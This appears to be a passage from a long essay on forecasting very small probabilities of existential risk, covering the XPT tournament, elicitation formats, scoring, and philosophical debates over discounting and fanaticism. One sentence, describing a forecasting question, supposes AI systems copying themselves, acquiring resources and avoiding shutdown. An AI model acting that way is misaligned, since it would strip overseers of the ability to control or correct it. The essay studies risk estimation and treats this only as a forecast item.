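The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about the near future (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

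Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants gave their forecasts in private, then debated them online in teams. Cash prizes went to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

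A bonus payable in 2100 would give people little incentive, so for the long-run questions the organisers also paid people to predict what the other participants would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But the method can't correct the superforecasters' own mistakes.

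The median forecasts for 2100 in the table come from the interview and from a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. "Catastrophe" means that at least 10% of the world's population dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
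| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The two groups differ most on catastrophe and least on nuclear extinction in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates is much larger for extinction than for catastrophe. One would expect this if people's errors are mostly relative. A factor of six to eight is also close to the factor of ten that Barak allows as the best case.

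People disagree even about which risks are greater when the probabilities are below one in a thousand. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction is 0.01% for an engineered pathogen and about seven times that for nuclear war. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord guesses that engineered pandemics pose 30 times as much existential risk as nuclear war. Existential risk includes outcomes other than extinction, but that is unlikely to explain why the two ratios differ by a factor of about 200.

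Months of debate did little to close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The experts lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters lowered theirs from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the experts' estimate fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

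The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% estimate for AI therefore comes from people who chose to spend months on the subject, and other AI experts might give a different number.

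### A change of wording

The institute also asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the medians of the experts and the superforecasters.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw a list of events with known probabilities. A fair coin lands tails one time in 2, lightning kills about one person in 300,000, and a random newborn has about one chance in 10 million of becoming US president. They then gave their estimates by completing the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first medians.

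The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples given with it, so it can't show which change caused the drop. The examples certainly mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people picked the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction seemed as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, the estimate of one in 15 million is no better as a measurement than the estimate of 5%.

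A percentage scale has the opposite bias, because most of the numbers people think of using are between 1 and 99. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Surveys that use percentages can disagree. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The college graduates' figure was 2%. For extinction from any cause, *Public opinion about existential risk* reports a median of 5% over 100 years, the same as the graduates gave.

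Barak was too generous to the general public, since a change of wording changed their answers by far more than a factor of ten. Experts and superforecasters may be steadier because they have more practice with small numbers. But by the time of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second wording on them, so nobody knew how much it would have changed their estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

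### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
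| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone would not discredit the superforecasters. But they underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the experts gave each outcome two to four times their probability. Multiplying those ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the outcomes as independent. All four depended on the same rapid progress in AI, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

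Forecasters erred in the other direction on climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. The actual amount was about 10,000 tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the public. Individual forecasters still did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

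The institute had hoped that accuracy on these near-term questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

### Why scoring hardly helps

More results of this kind would do little to identify who judges very small probabilities well. Suppose two forecasters each assess the same 1,000 independent events. One gives every event a probability of 10⁻³ and the other gives every event 10⁻⁶. None of the events happens. The first forecaster had given that result a probability of (1 − 10⁻³)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368, and the second had given it (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.999. The *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecaster over the other, is:

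0.999 / 0.368 ≈ 2.7

A thousand trials without an occurrence provide only weak evidence for a forecast of 10⁻⁶ over one of 10⁻³. Someone who started with no preference between the two would end up only 73% confident in the lower forecast. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take about 3,000 trials without an occurrence, or about 3 million if the forecasts were 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

An event that does happen is far more informative. If exactly one of the 1,000 occurs, the odds become about 370 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 10⁻³. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way, because there would be no survivors.

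Some scoring methods hide even this difference. The Brier score, a common one, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If none of the 1,000 events happens, the two forecasters' total scores differ by only 0.001. By comparison, saying 60% instead of 50% for a single event that doesn't happen adds 0.11 to a forecaster's score. In a tournament that mixes ordinary and very rare events, the Brier score almost entirely reflects skill on the ordinary ones.

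*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) accepts that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly, because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Some long-range forecasts of rare changes have been scored, however. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with rare events decades away, though these events were common enough for some to occur within 25 years.

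### Ignoring small chances and exaggerating them

According to Morris, people usually act as if very unlikely events had zero probability, but when asked to think about such an event, they tend to treat it as much more likely than it is. Asking people for a forecast can therefore distort their answer.

The research that Morris cites is about choices. In prospect theory, a model that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight*, which can differ from the outcome's probability. Suppose a homeowner has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 in a flood, an expected loss of $5. If the homeowner values money in proportion to its amount and would pay at most $20 for insurance, the decision weight is 4 in 1,000, four times the probability. A neighbour who never thinks about floods and would pay nothing has a decision weight of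 zero.

The homeowner may know the true probability, and people who buy lottery tickets can read the odds on the back. A large decision weight is therefore a different problem from a bad estimate, and better forecasts might not correct it.

Surveys can also exaggerate tiny probabilities, because a probability can't go below zero and so most mistakes push it upwards. If 990 people answer one in a million and ten misread the question and answer 50%, the average is 0.5%, or 5,000 times what nearly everyone believes. The median stays at one in a million. But the median is also too high if most people make the same upward mistake, as they may have done when answering in percentages.

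Whether people overestimate or underestimate tiny probabilities matters for policy. Some advocates of caution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the lower figure as the higher one. Stan Pinsent, who commented on Morris's post, suspects that people say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they almost never think about events as rare as the second. If he is right, forecasts of the smallest risks already tend to be too high, and rounding them up would exaggerate them further. He suggests making the direction of the error a research priority.

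### Better ways to ask

Researchers have long known that the format of the question matters. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get thousands of probabilities from specialists in cancer of the oesophagus. When the specialists marked their answers on a line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1, they tended to space the marks to look attractive. Asking them to picture 100 patients of a particular kind also failed, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and few could imagine so many. Comparing each probability with a lottery took too long, and many of the lotteries were hard to imagine.

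Forecasters who answer in the form "1 in X" can write one in a million as easily as one in a hundred. Pinsent suggests first asking for the order of magnitude, such as whether the chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then asking the forecaster to narrow it down. This avoids a list of examples, though the choice of ranges could still influence the answer.

The institute's preferred remedy is comparison with known risks. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. After he told her that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly allergies were probably more common and changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about one in 50,000. In her case the comparison improved the estimate, but she knew something about both allergies and lightning,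 and no one has comparable knowledge of how often advanced technology destroys a species.

*Decomposition* divides a question into parts that are easier to judge. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, notes that the tournament defined extinction as the death of 99.99994% of a population of 8 billion. He suspects that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, but even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive. He proposes asking about several levels of loss in turn, and expects this to produce much lower estimates of extinction. It might, but critics of Carlsmith's method warn that long chains of steps also tend to produce answers that are too low.

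A simple check is to show forecasters what their answers imply. In Pinsent's example, someone puts the existential risk from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%. This implies that 80% of the biological risk is natural, which they may not believe. The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to 0.46%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. Medians do not have to add up, and other causes may fill the gap. But a forecaster whose own answers looked like this would have a reason to revise one of them.

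Researchers can test which formats work by using risks with known answers, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, or simulated worlds in which they set the probabilities themselves. In 2024 Karger described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some formats gave more accurate forecasts of low probabilities than others. The experiment had data from only a few hundred people, and Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy check in 2025, it still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

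### Replies to the precision argument

Some small probabilities can be calculated exactly. In a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49, each ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching them all. Others can be estimated by counting how often an event happens. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the yearly risk of dying in a flood in the United States at one in 8 million, and in an earthquake at one in 9 million.

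Barak could answer that he was writing about distant events, with no fair draw or past record to go by. Karger suggests an intermediate case, the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. The present rate is a useful guide, though housing, medicine and the weather may all change. The probability of extinction is hard to estimate because there are no comparable events to count, and that would be just as much of an obstacle if the probability were 30%.

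Replacing the numbers with words would lose information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of mass atrocities, reports research by Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others which found that geopolitical forecasts were less accurate when expressed in verbal phrases or on scales with too few categories. The loss of accuracy was especially large for very rare events. This is direct evidence against rounding everything below 1% to "can't be ruled out". It does not show that anyone can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, since testing that would take millions of forecasts.

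Being unsure how small a probability is doesn't justify treating it as zero. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, and gives each value equal weight. The average is 0.22%, or about one in 450. Treating the chance as zero would require certainty that all five values are wrong. However, 90% of the average comes from the 10⁻² value, and a more sceptical forecaster would give that value much less weight.

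Karger recommends trying several estimates in a decision to see whether the choice changes. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk from AI exceeds 0.1%, both the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% support it, and decision-makers don't need to settle which is right. If the measure is worthwhile only above 1%, the two estimates lead to opposite choices. Decision-makers should then admit that they don't know, or look for a measure whose value doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

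### Replies to the measurement argument

A reader of Barak's essay objected that people improve many things without measuring them. The reader's examples, a marriage and the happiness of employees, are weak because a husband or a manager gets constant feedback, even if no one writes down a number. Computer memory is a better example. Finney's estimate of the rate of undetected errors was about ten orders of magnitude higher than that of Gunn and colleagues, but an engineer can know that a parity bit helps without knowing which estimate is right. The parity bit detects any error in which one bit flips, however often such errors occur.

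People can therefore know that they have reduced a risk without knowing how large it was, as long as they understand how the reduction works. This is harder when the mechanism involves governments. Removing half of the world's nuclear warheads would probably lower the risk of extinction, but no one can calculate by how much. Barak still accepts the number of warheads as a proxy for the risk, and compares it to the imperfect benchmarks that have helped machine learning researchers make progress.

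Good proxies for other risks are hard to find. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers might change people's estimates of the risk from AI. Forecasters can check the answers to such questions within a few years, which is close to what Barak asks for.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's project with 22 people. One side put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood one another's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates. They also estimated how their views would change depending on whether particular events happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most informative of these questions would probably close only about one percentage point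 of the 25-point gap.

One question that did matter to the sceptics was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. By the law of total probability, if the evaluator found no such thing, their estimate should fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

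Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the worried group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% for this century may still expect serious danger later.

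## Whether some probabilities are low enough to ignore

Most people do nothing about a one-in-a-million risk, and for three centuries some mathematicians and philosophers have argued that this is reasonable. They would treat any outcome below a certain probability as impossible, however good or bad it would be. Philosophers call this *discounting small probabilities*.

### Three centuries of thresholds

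The idea comes from a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, now the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The game ends on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ and then pays 2ⁿ dollars, so each possible length adds one dollar to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

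The expected winnings are infinite, so someone who cared only about them would give everything they owned to play once, even though half of all games pay $2. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes Bernoulli's solution, that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

His cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued instead that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If the worth of a prize grows with the logarithm of its dollar amount, for example, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed $4. But this answer fails if the prizes grow faster. With prizes of $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, the logarithms double at every toss and the expected worth is infinite again.

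Discounting works for any list of prizes because it cuts the sum off after a fixed number of tosses, but its supporters have to choose the cutoff. The naturalist Buffon chose the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. The mathematician Condorcet used the difference between the daily death risks of men aged 47 and 37, because nobody worried about it. In 1943 Émile Borel, another French mathematician, proposed one in a million for a single person's decisions. The philosopher Bradley Monton disregards anything about as unlikely as fifty tails in a row. The last column of the table gives the value of the St Petersburg game to someone who ignores every outcome below the threshold.

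| Proposed by | Threshold | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
| Borel, for one person | 1 in a million | $19 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

Monton's threshold is 200 billion times lower than Buffon's, yet it raises the value of the game less than fourfold. We therefore can't use intuitions about a fair price to tell which threshold is right. Monton accepts that the choice of threshold is subjective, within reason.

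Borel set lower thresholds for events on larger scales. For the whole Earth, he divided one in a million by a billion, roughly the number of people, to get 10⁻¹⁵. For the universe, he suggested 10⁻⁵⁰.

Regulators have set similar thresholds. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration settled on a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as low enough to disregard for residues of animal drugs in food. Such a rule suits harms that affect people individually. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction poses the same risk to each person alive, but it also threatens everyone who would have lived later, whom the rule does not count.

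### Two modern defences

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that rational people may discount small probabilities, though they don't have to. Everyone agrees that an outcome with probability zero can be ignored. But people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities exactly, so any practical rule must tolerate a small error, ε. Smith concluded that people may also ignore outcomes whose probability is below ε.

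*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) replies that this argument has no stopping point. If the rule about zero must tolerate an error of ε, so must the new rule about ε, which allows people to ignore probabilities up to 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability. Smith himself prefers a threshold that varies from gamble to gamble, which avoids a universal cut-off but also allows some extreme long shots.

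Monton goes further than Smith in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and argues that people *should* discount small probabilities. He writes that those who maximise expected utility can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". Gambles with a high expected value pay off on average over a long run, but each person has only one life. Someone who took a gamble every second for 80 years, each with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success, would have about one chance in 400 million of ever winning.

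Wilkinson finds this more convincing for personal choices than for moral ones, because the state of the world depends on the decisions of many people. If ten billion people took such gambles every second for 80 years, they could expect about 25 wins between them. But they can be confident of winning some only if the gambles are largely independent. If everyone bets on the same theory and it is false, they all lose.

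### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Whether a risk falls below a fixed threshold depends on how someone divides it up. Suppose that in a country of 70 million people, everyone crosses one road a day and 2,000 are seriously injured doing so each year. The chance of serious injury is then about 8 in 100 million per crossing. Suppose also that not looking makes an injury 100 times as likely. The table shows the risk for someone who never looks.

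| Period | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|
| One crossing | 8 in a million |
| Two weeks | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| One year | 0.3% |
| 70 years | 18% |

Under Buffon's threshold, a pedestrian who decides each day separately can ignore the traffic, but one who plans for the next fortnight cannot. A lower threshold has the same problem, because the pedestrian can divide the risk more finely. At Borel's threshold of one in a million, the pedestrian could treat each of ten steps across the road as a separate risk of 0.8 in a million, and so ignore them all.

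The natural remedy is to apply the threshold to a lifetime of crossings, but a lifetime also includes flights, meals and thunderstorms, and if all its dangers are added together, hardly any of them can be ignored. Pruss (2022) considers the accumulation of small probabilities over a long run the biggest objection to discounting them. He proposes trimming extreme values instead, so that a very unlikely prize counts as no better than the best prize that is likely enough to matter. Someone who trimmed over a whole lifetime would still count the 18% risk of injury, but someone who trimmed each crossing separately would ignore the small risks that add up to it.

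People can also divide a risk among many potential victims. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of being hit, each could accept the risk in return for a moment's excitement, even though on average one person would be hit.

In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is approaching and many operators of defence systems could each try to stop it, at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. If ten million operators tried, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But if each operator ignored a chance that small, none would try. Kosonen discusses having each operator consider the group's chance of success instead of their own, but the right choice for one operator would then depend on what distant strangers could do.

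Cryptographers avoid the slicing problem because their definition of "negligible" allows for repetition, while a fixed threshold does not. The definition is practical in cryptography because engineers can lengthen a key if they expect more repetitions. No comparable adjustment would make pandemics rarer.

Aviation is a closer model. The regulators who set the 10⁻⁹ target first capped the total risk from system failures, then divided it among the possible failures. Dividing the failures into narrower categories would have given each one a smaller share without changing the total. This method requires a list of everything that contributes to the risk.

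### Naive and tail discounting

Supporters of discounting also have to say which outcomes the threshold applies to. The simplest version, which Kosonen calls *naive discounting*, removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and then maximises expected utility over the rest. Its results depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, far above any threshold in the table. But if that risk is spread evenly over the century's roughly 877,000 hours, the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is about one in 5 million, and someone using Borel's threshold could ignore every hour in turn.

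Grouping outcomes of equal value doesn't solve this. Kosonen points out that extinction on 15 February and extinction on 16 February differ slightly in value, because people would live one day longer in the second case. The probability of extinction on each possible date could therefore fall below the threshold even if extinction were nearly certain.

*Tail discounting* avoids the problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe it roughly as follows:

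1. Arrange all the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best.
2. Set aside the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, and the best outcomes, up to the same total.
3. Compare choices by the expected value of what remains.
4. Use the parts set aside only to break ties.

Describing an outcome in more detail doesn't move it along the scale, so slicing extinction by the hour makes no difference.

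The two methods can disagree about extinction. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and the chance of extinction is one in 100,000. Naive discounting ignores extinction if extinction counts as a single outcome. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a future so full of suffering that it is worse than extinction, and about a 95% chance of a future better than extinction. Tail discounting then keeps extinction in the decision, because the worse and better futures are both more likely than the threshold. Kosonen thinks the real situation is like this, so tail discounting would not justify ignoring extinction even if extinction were very unlikely.

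This result depends on there being some chance of a future worse than extinction. If nothing could be worse, the same one-in-100,000 chance would fall in the bottom tail and be ignored. It seems odd that the case for preventing extinction should depend on the chance of something even worse.

For many current estimates, the choice of method hardly matters. The superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction by 2100, for example, is above every threshold in the table. Kosonen cites a much lower estimate, one in 15 billion, for extinction from a large asteroid in the next hundred years. If that counts as a single outcome, naive discounting removes it at Buffon's, Condorcet's or Borel's personal threshold, but not at Monton's.

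Another weakness of tail discounting, Kosonen points out, is that people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. The following example, with invented numbers, is adapted from one that Kosonen uses against a related view, on which people ignore whatever they know won't happen. Lottery ticket A pays $10 million for seven correct numbers, a chance of one in 10 million. Ticket B pays $1,000 for at least five correct numbers, a chance of one in 10,000. With a threshold of one in a million, A is worth nothing except as a tiebreaker, and B is worth about 10 cents.

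Suppose the owner of B can swap it for A if the first five numbers are correct. A would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of winning and be worth about $10,000, so the owner would want to swap. But before the draw, planning to hold B and then swap amounts to holding A, which the owner considers worthless. The owner would therefore pay a few cents now to prevent the offer, even though they could refuse it later for free. Someone who maximised expected value would welcome the offer.

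### The devil's chain of trades

Those who reject discounting have to accept some extreme gambles. *Fanaticism*, as Wilkinson defines it, is the view that for any sure good, and for any probability above zero, there is a prize large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view *recklessness*. The usual argument for it has two premises:

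1. *Trade-offs*: a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then a 0.999² chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

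| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | just over 1 in 10,000 |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Every trade makes the expected number of years almost ten times as large. Someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

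If the first premise is true, each ticket is better than the one before. By transitivity, the last is better than the first, which is fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that anyone who evaluates gambles must be *reckless* and take the whole chain, be *timid* and refuse some slight reduction in probability whatever the prize, or give up transitivity. Naive discounting with Buffon's threshold is timid, since someone who follows it accepts the first 9,205 trades and refuses the next.

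### What each escape costs

Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. They might pay a cent for each of the 50,000 trades and another cent to get the first ticket back. They would then hold the same ticket as before and be $500.01 poorer.

Timidity has several problems, the most obvious of which arises near the threshold. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent. Tail discounting also implies that, if the threshold is one in 100,000, a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a big enough prize is better than any given sure good. Few people who dislike extreme gambles would be much more comfortable with that than with gambles at lower odds.

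Timidity can also require rejecting very attractive improvements. Suppose a rescue device has a 10% chance of activating, in which case it will save 1,000 people. An engineer can change it so that, if it activates, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves 999. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the device has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Some timid theories rank this below the original device, so anyone who holds such a theory and accepts transitivity must reject at least one of the changes.

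A common timid alternative to discounting is to put an upper limit on utility. This stops expected value from growing without end, but it also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. They might refuse to raise their prize for heads in a coin toss from 10¹⁰ years to 10⁸⁰ if it meant one extra second of misery on tails. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) rejects fanaticism and gives this as a reason to prefer discounting.

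If the prizes in the St Petersburg game are lives and every life counts equally, the game is better than any result it could produce. A player who had just won a billion lives would exchange them for another game, even though the new game would probably yield two or four. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory allows a game that is better than all its possible results, unless the theory breaks the rule that one gamble is at least as good as another if it always turns out at least as well.

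Recklessness also makes infinite prizes outweigh finite ones. If a tiny chance of enough finite happiness is better than a guaranteed century of life, an equal chance of infinite happiness must be better too, and this holds for any chance above zero. A reckless person would have to spend their time looking for the action most likely to produce an infinite good, however far-fetched that action seemed.

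Wilkinson answers that our intuition that fanaticism is absurd deserves little trust, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. This weakens the appeal to intuition, but the problems with the St Petersburg game and infinite prizes remain, because they come from reasoning.

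### The argument from distant lives

Wilkinson also defends fanaticism without the chain of trades, using two principles. Under *stochastic dominance*, a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Under *separability*, things nobody can affect, such as how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, should not change which of two options is better.

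Barrett gives an example with five equally likely states of the world. One option is certain to save one life, and the other has a 20% chance of saving 1,000. The number of happy lives far away, which no one can influence, also depends on the state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
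| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble + distant lives | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + distant lives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the distant lives included, the gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 lives, and the sure thing gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The gamble is therefore better by stochastic dominance, and separability implies that it is also better without the distant lives. The same construction works for any probability, however small. With a million states, it shows that a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly more than a million lives is better than saving one for certain.

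Anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps stochastic dominance must therefore let some choices depend on distant lives that those choices don't affect. In principle, they might need to study ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support.

But the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell has shown that the two principles contradict each other if value has no upper limit. Barrett explains this with a pointer that lands left or right with equal probability. A game called Leftie gives two lives if the pointer lands left. If it lands right, the game gives 4, 8, 16 and so on, depending on a series of coin tosses. Rightie is the same with left and right reversed. Both games have the same possible outcomes as the St Petersburg game, with the same probabilities, so by stochastic dominance they are equally good. Now suppose another copy of Leftie, settled by the same pointer and coin, determines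 how many distant lives there are. Leftie plus the copy gives 4, 8, 16 and so on with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Rightie plus the copy gives 6, 10, 18 and so on with the same probabilities, always two lives more. Adding the same distant lives to both games has therefore made Rightie better than Leftie, although the two were equally good without them.

Fanatics therefore have to limit one of the principles too. They could save the argument by applying separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Barrett and Kosonen both want a reason for that restriction. Wilkinson (2023) maintains in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises can be defended against Russell's objection. Kosonen adds that discounting can violate separability even when the distant events are independent of the choice, which may be worse than violating it only in correlated cases like Leftie and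 Rightie.

### Vague thresholds and discounted differences

Barrett's main answer to the devil is that the threshold is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no single trade seems to make a probability negligible, even though 90% clearly isn't negligible and 2 × 10⁻²² clearly is. This explains why each trade looks attractive but the whole chain does not. It also means discounters don't have to defend an exact number like 1 in 144,768. However, someone facing the devil still has to stop at a particular trade, and slicing is as much a problem for a vague threshold as for a sharp one.

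Barrett prefers to discount unlikely *differences* instead of unlikely outcomes. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. Tail discounting favours the rescue. But if there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ happy lives will exist anyway, that outcome is no longer in the tail, and tail discounting favours the research. Barrett finds this change hard to accept, because the donor's chance of making a difference is still 10⁻¹⁸. Discounting differences favours the rescue in both cases.

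Ignoring small chances of making a difference works less well in the asteroid case. Each operator has a one-in-a-million chance of making a difference, so if the threshold were higher than that, each would stay idle. Tail discounting would let them act, because both survival and destruction are likely enough to count if the other operators are trying. Neither version handles both cases well without a further rule about when to count people's chances together.

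The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a complete theory. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he describes decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. On this view, someone could refuse the devil without saying which premise is false. But the failure comes from the size of the prize, and the value of humanity's future may be huge whether the chance of losing it is one in ten or one in a trillion. Someone who followed Schwitzgebel would still need a way to decide when to trust decision theory, and a probability threshold alone would not be enough.

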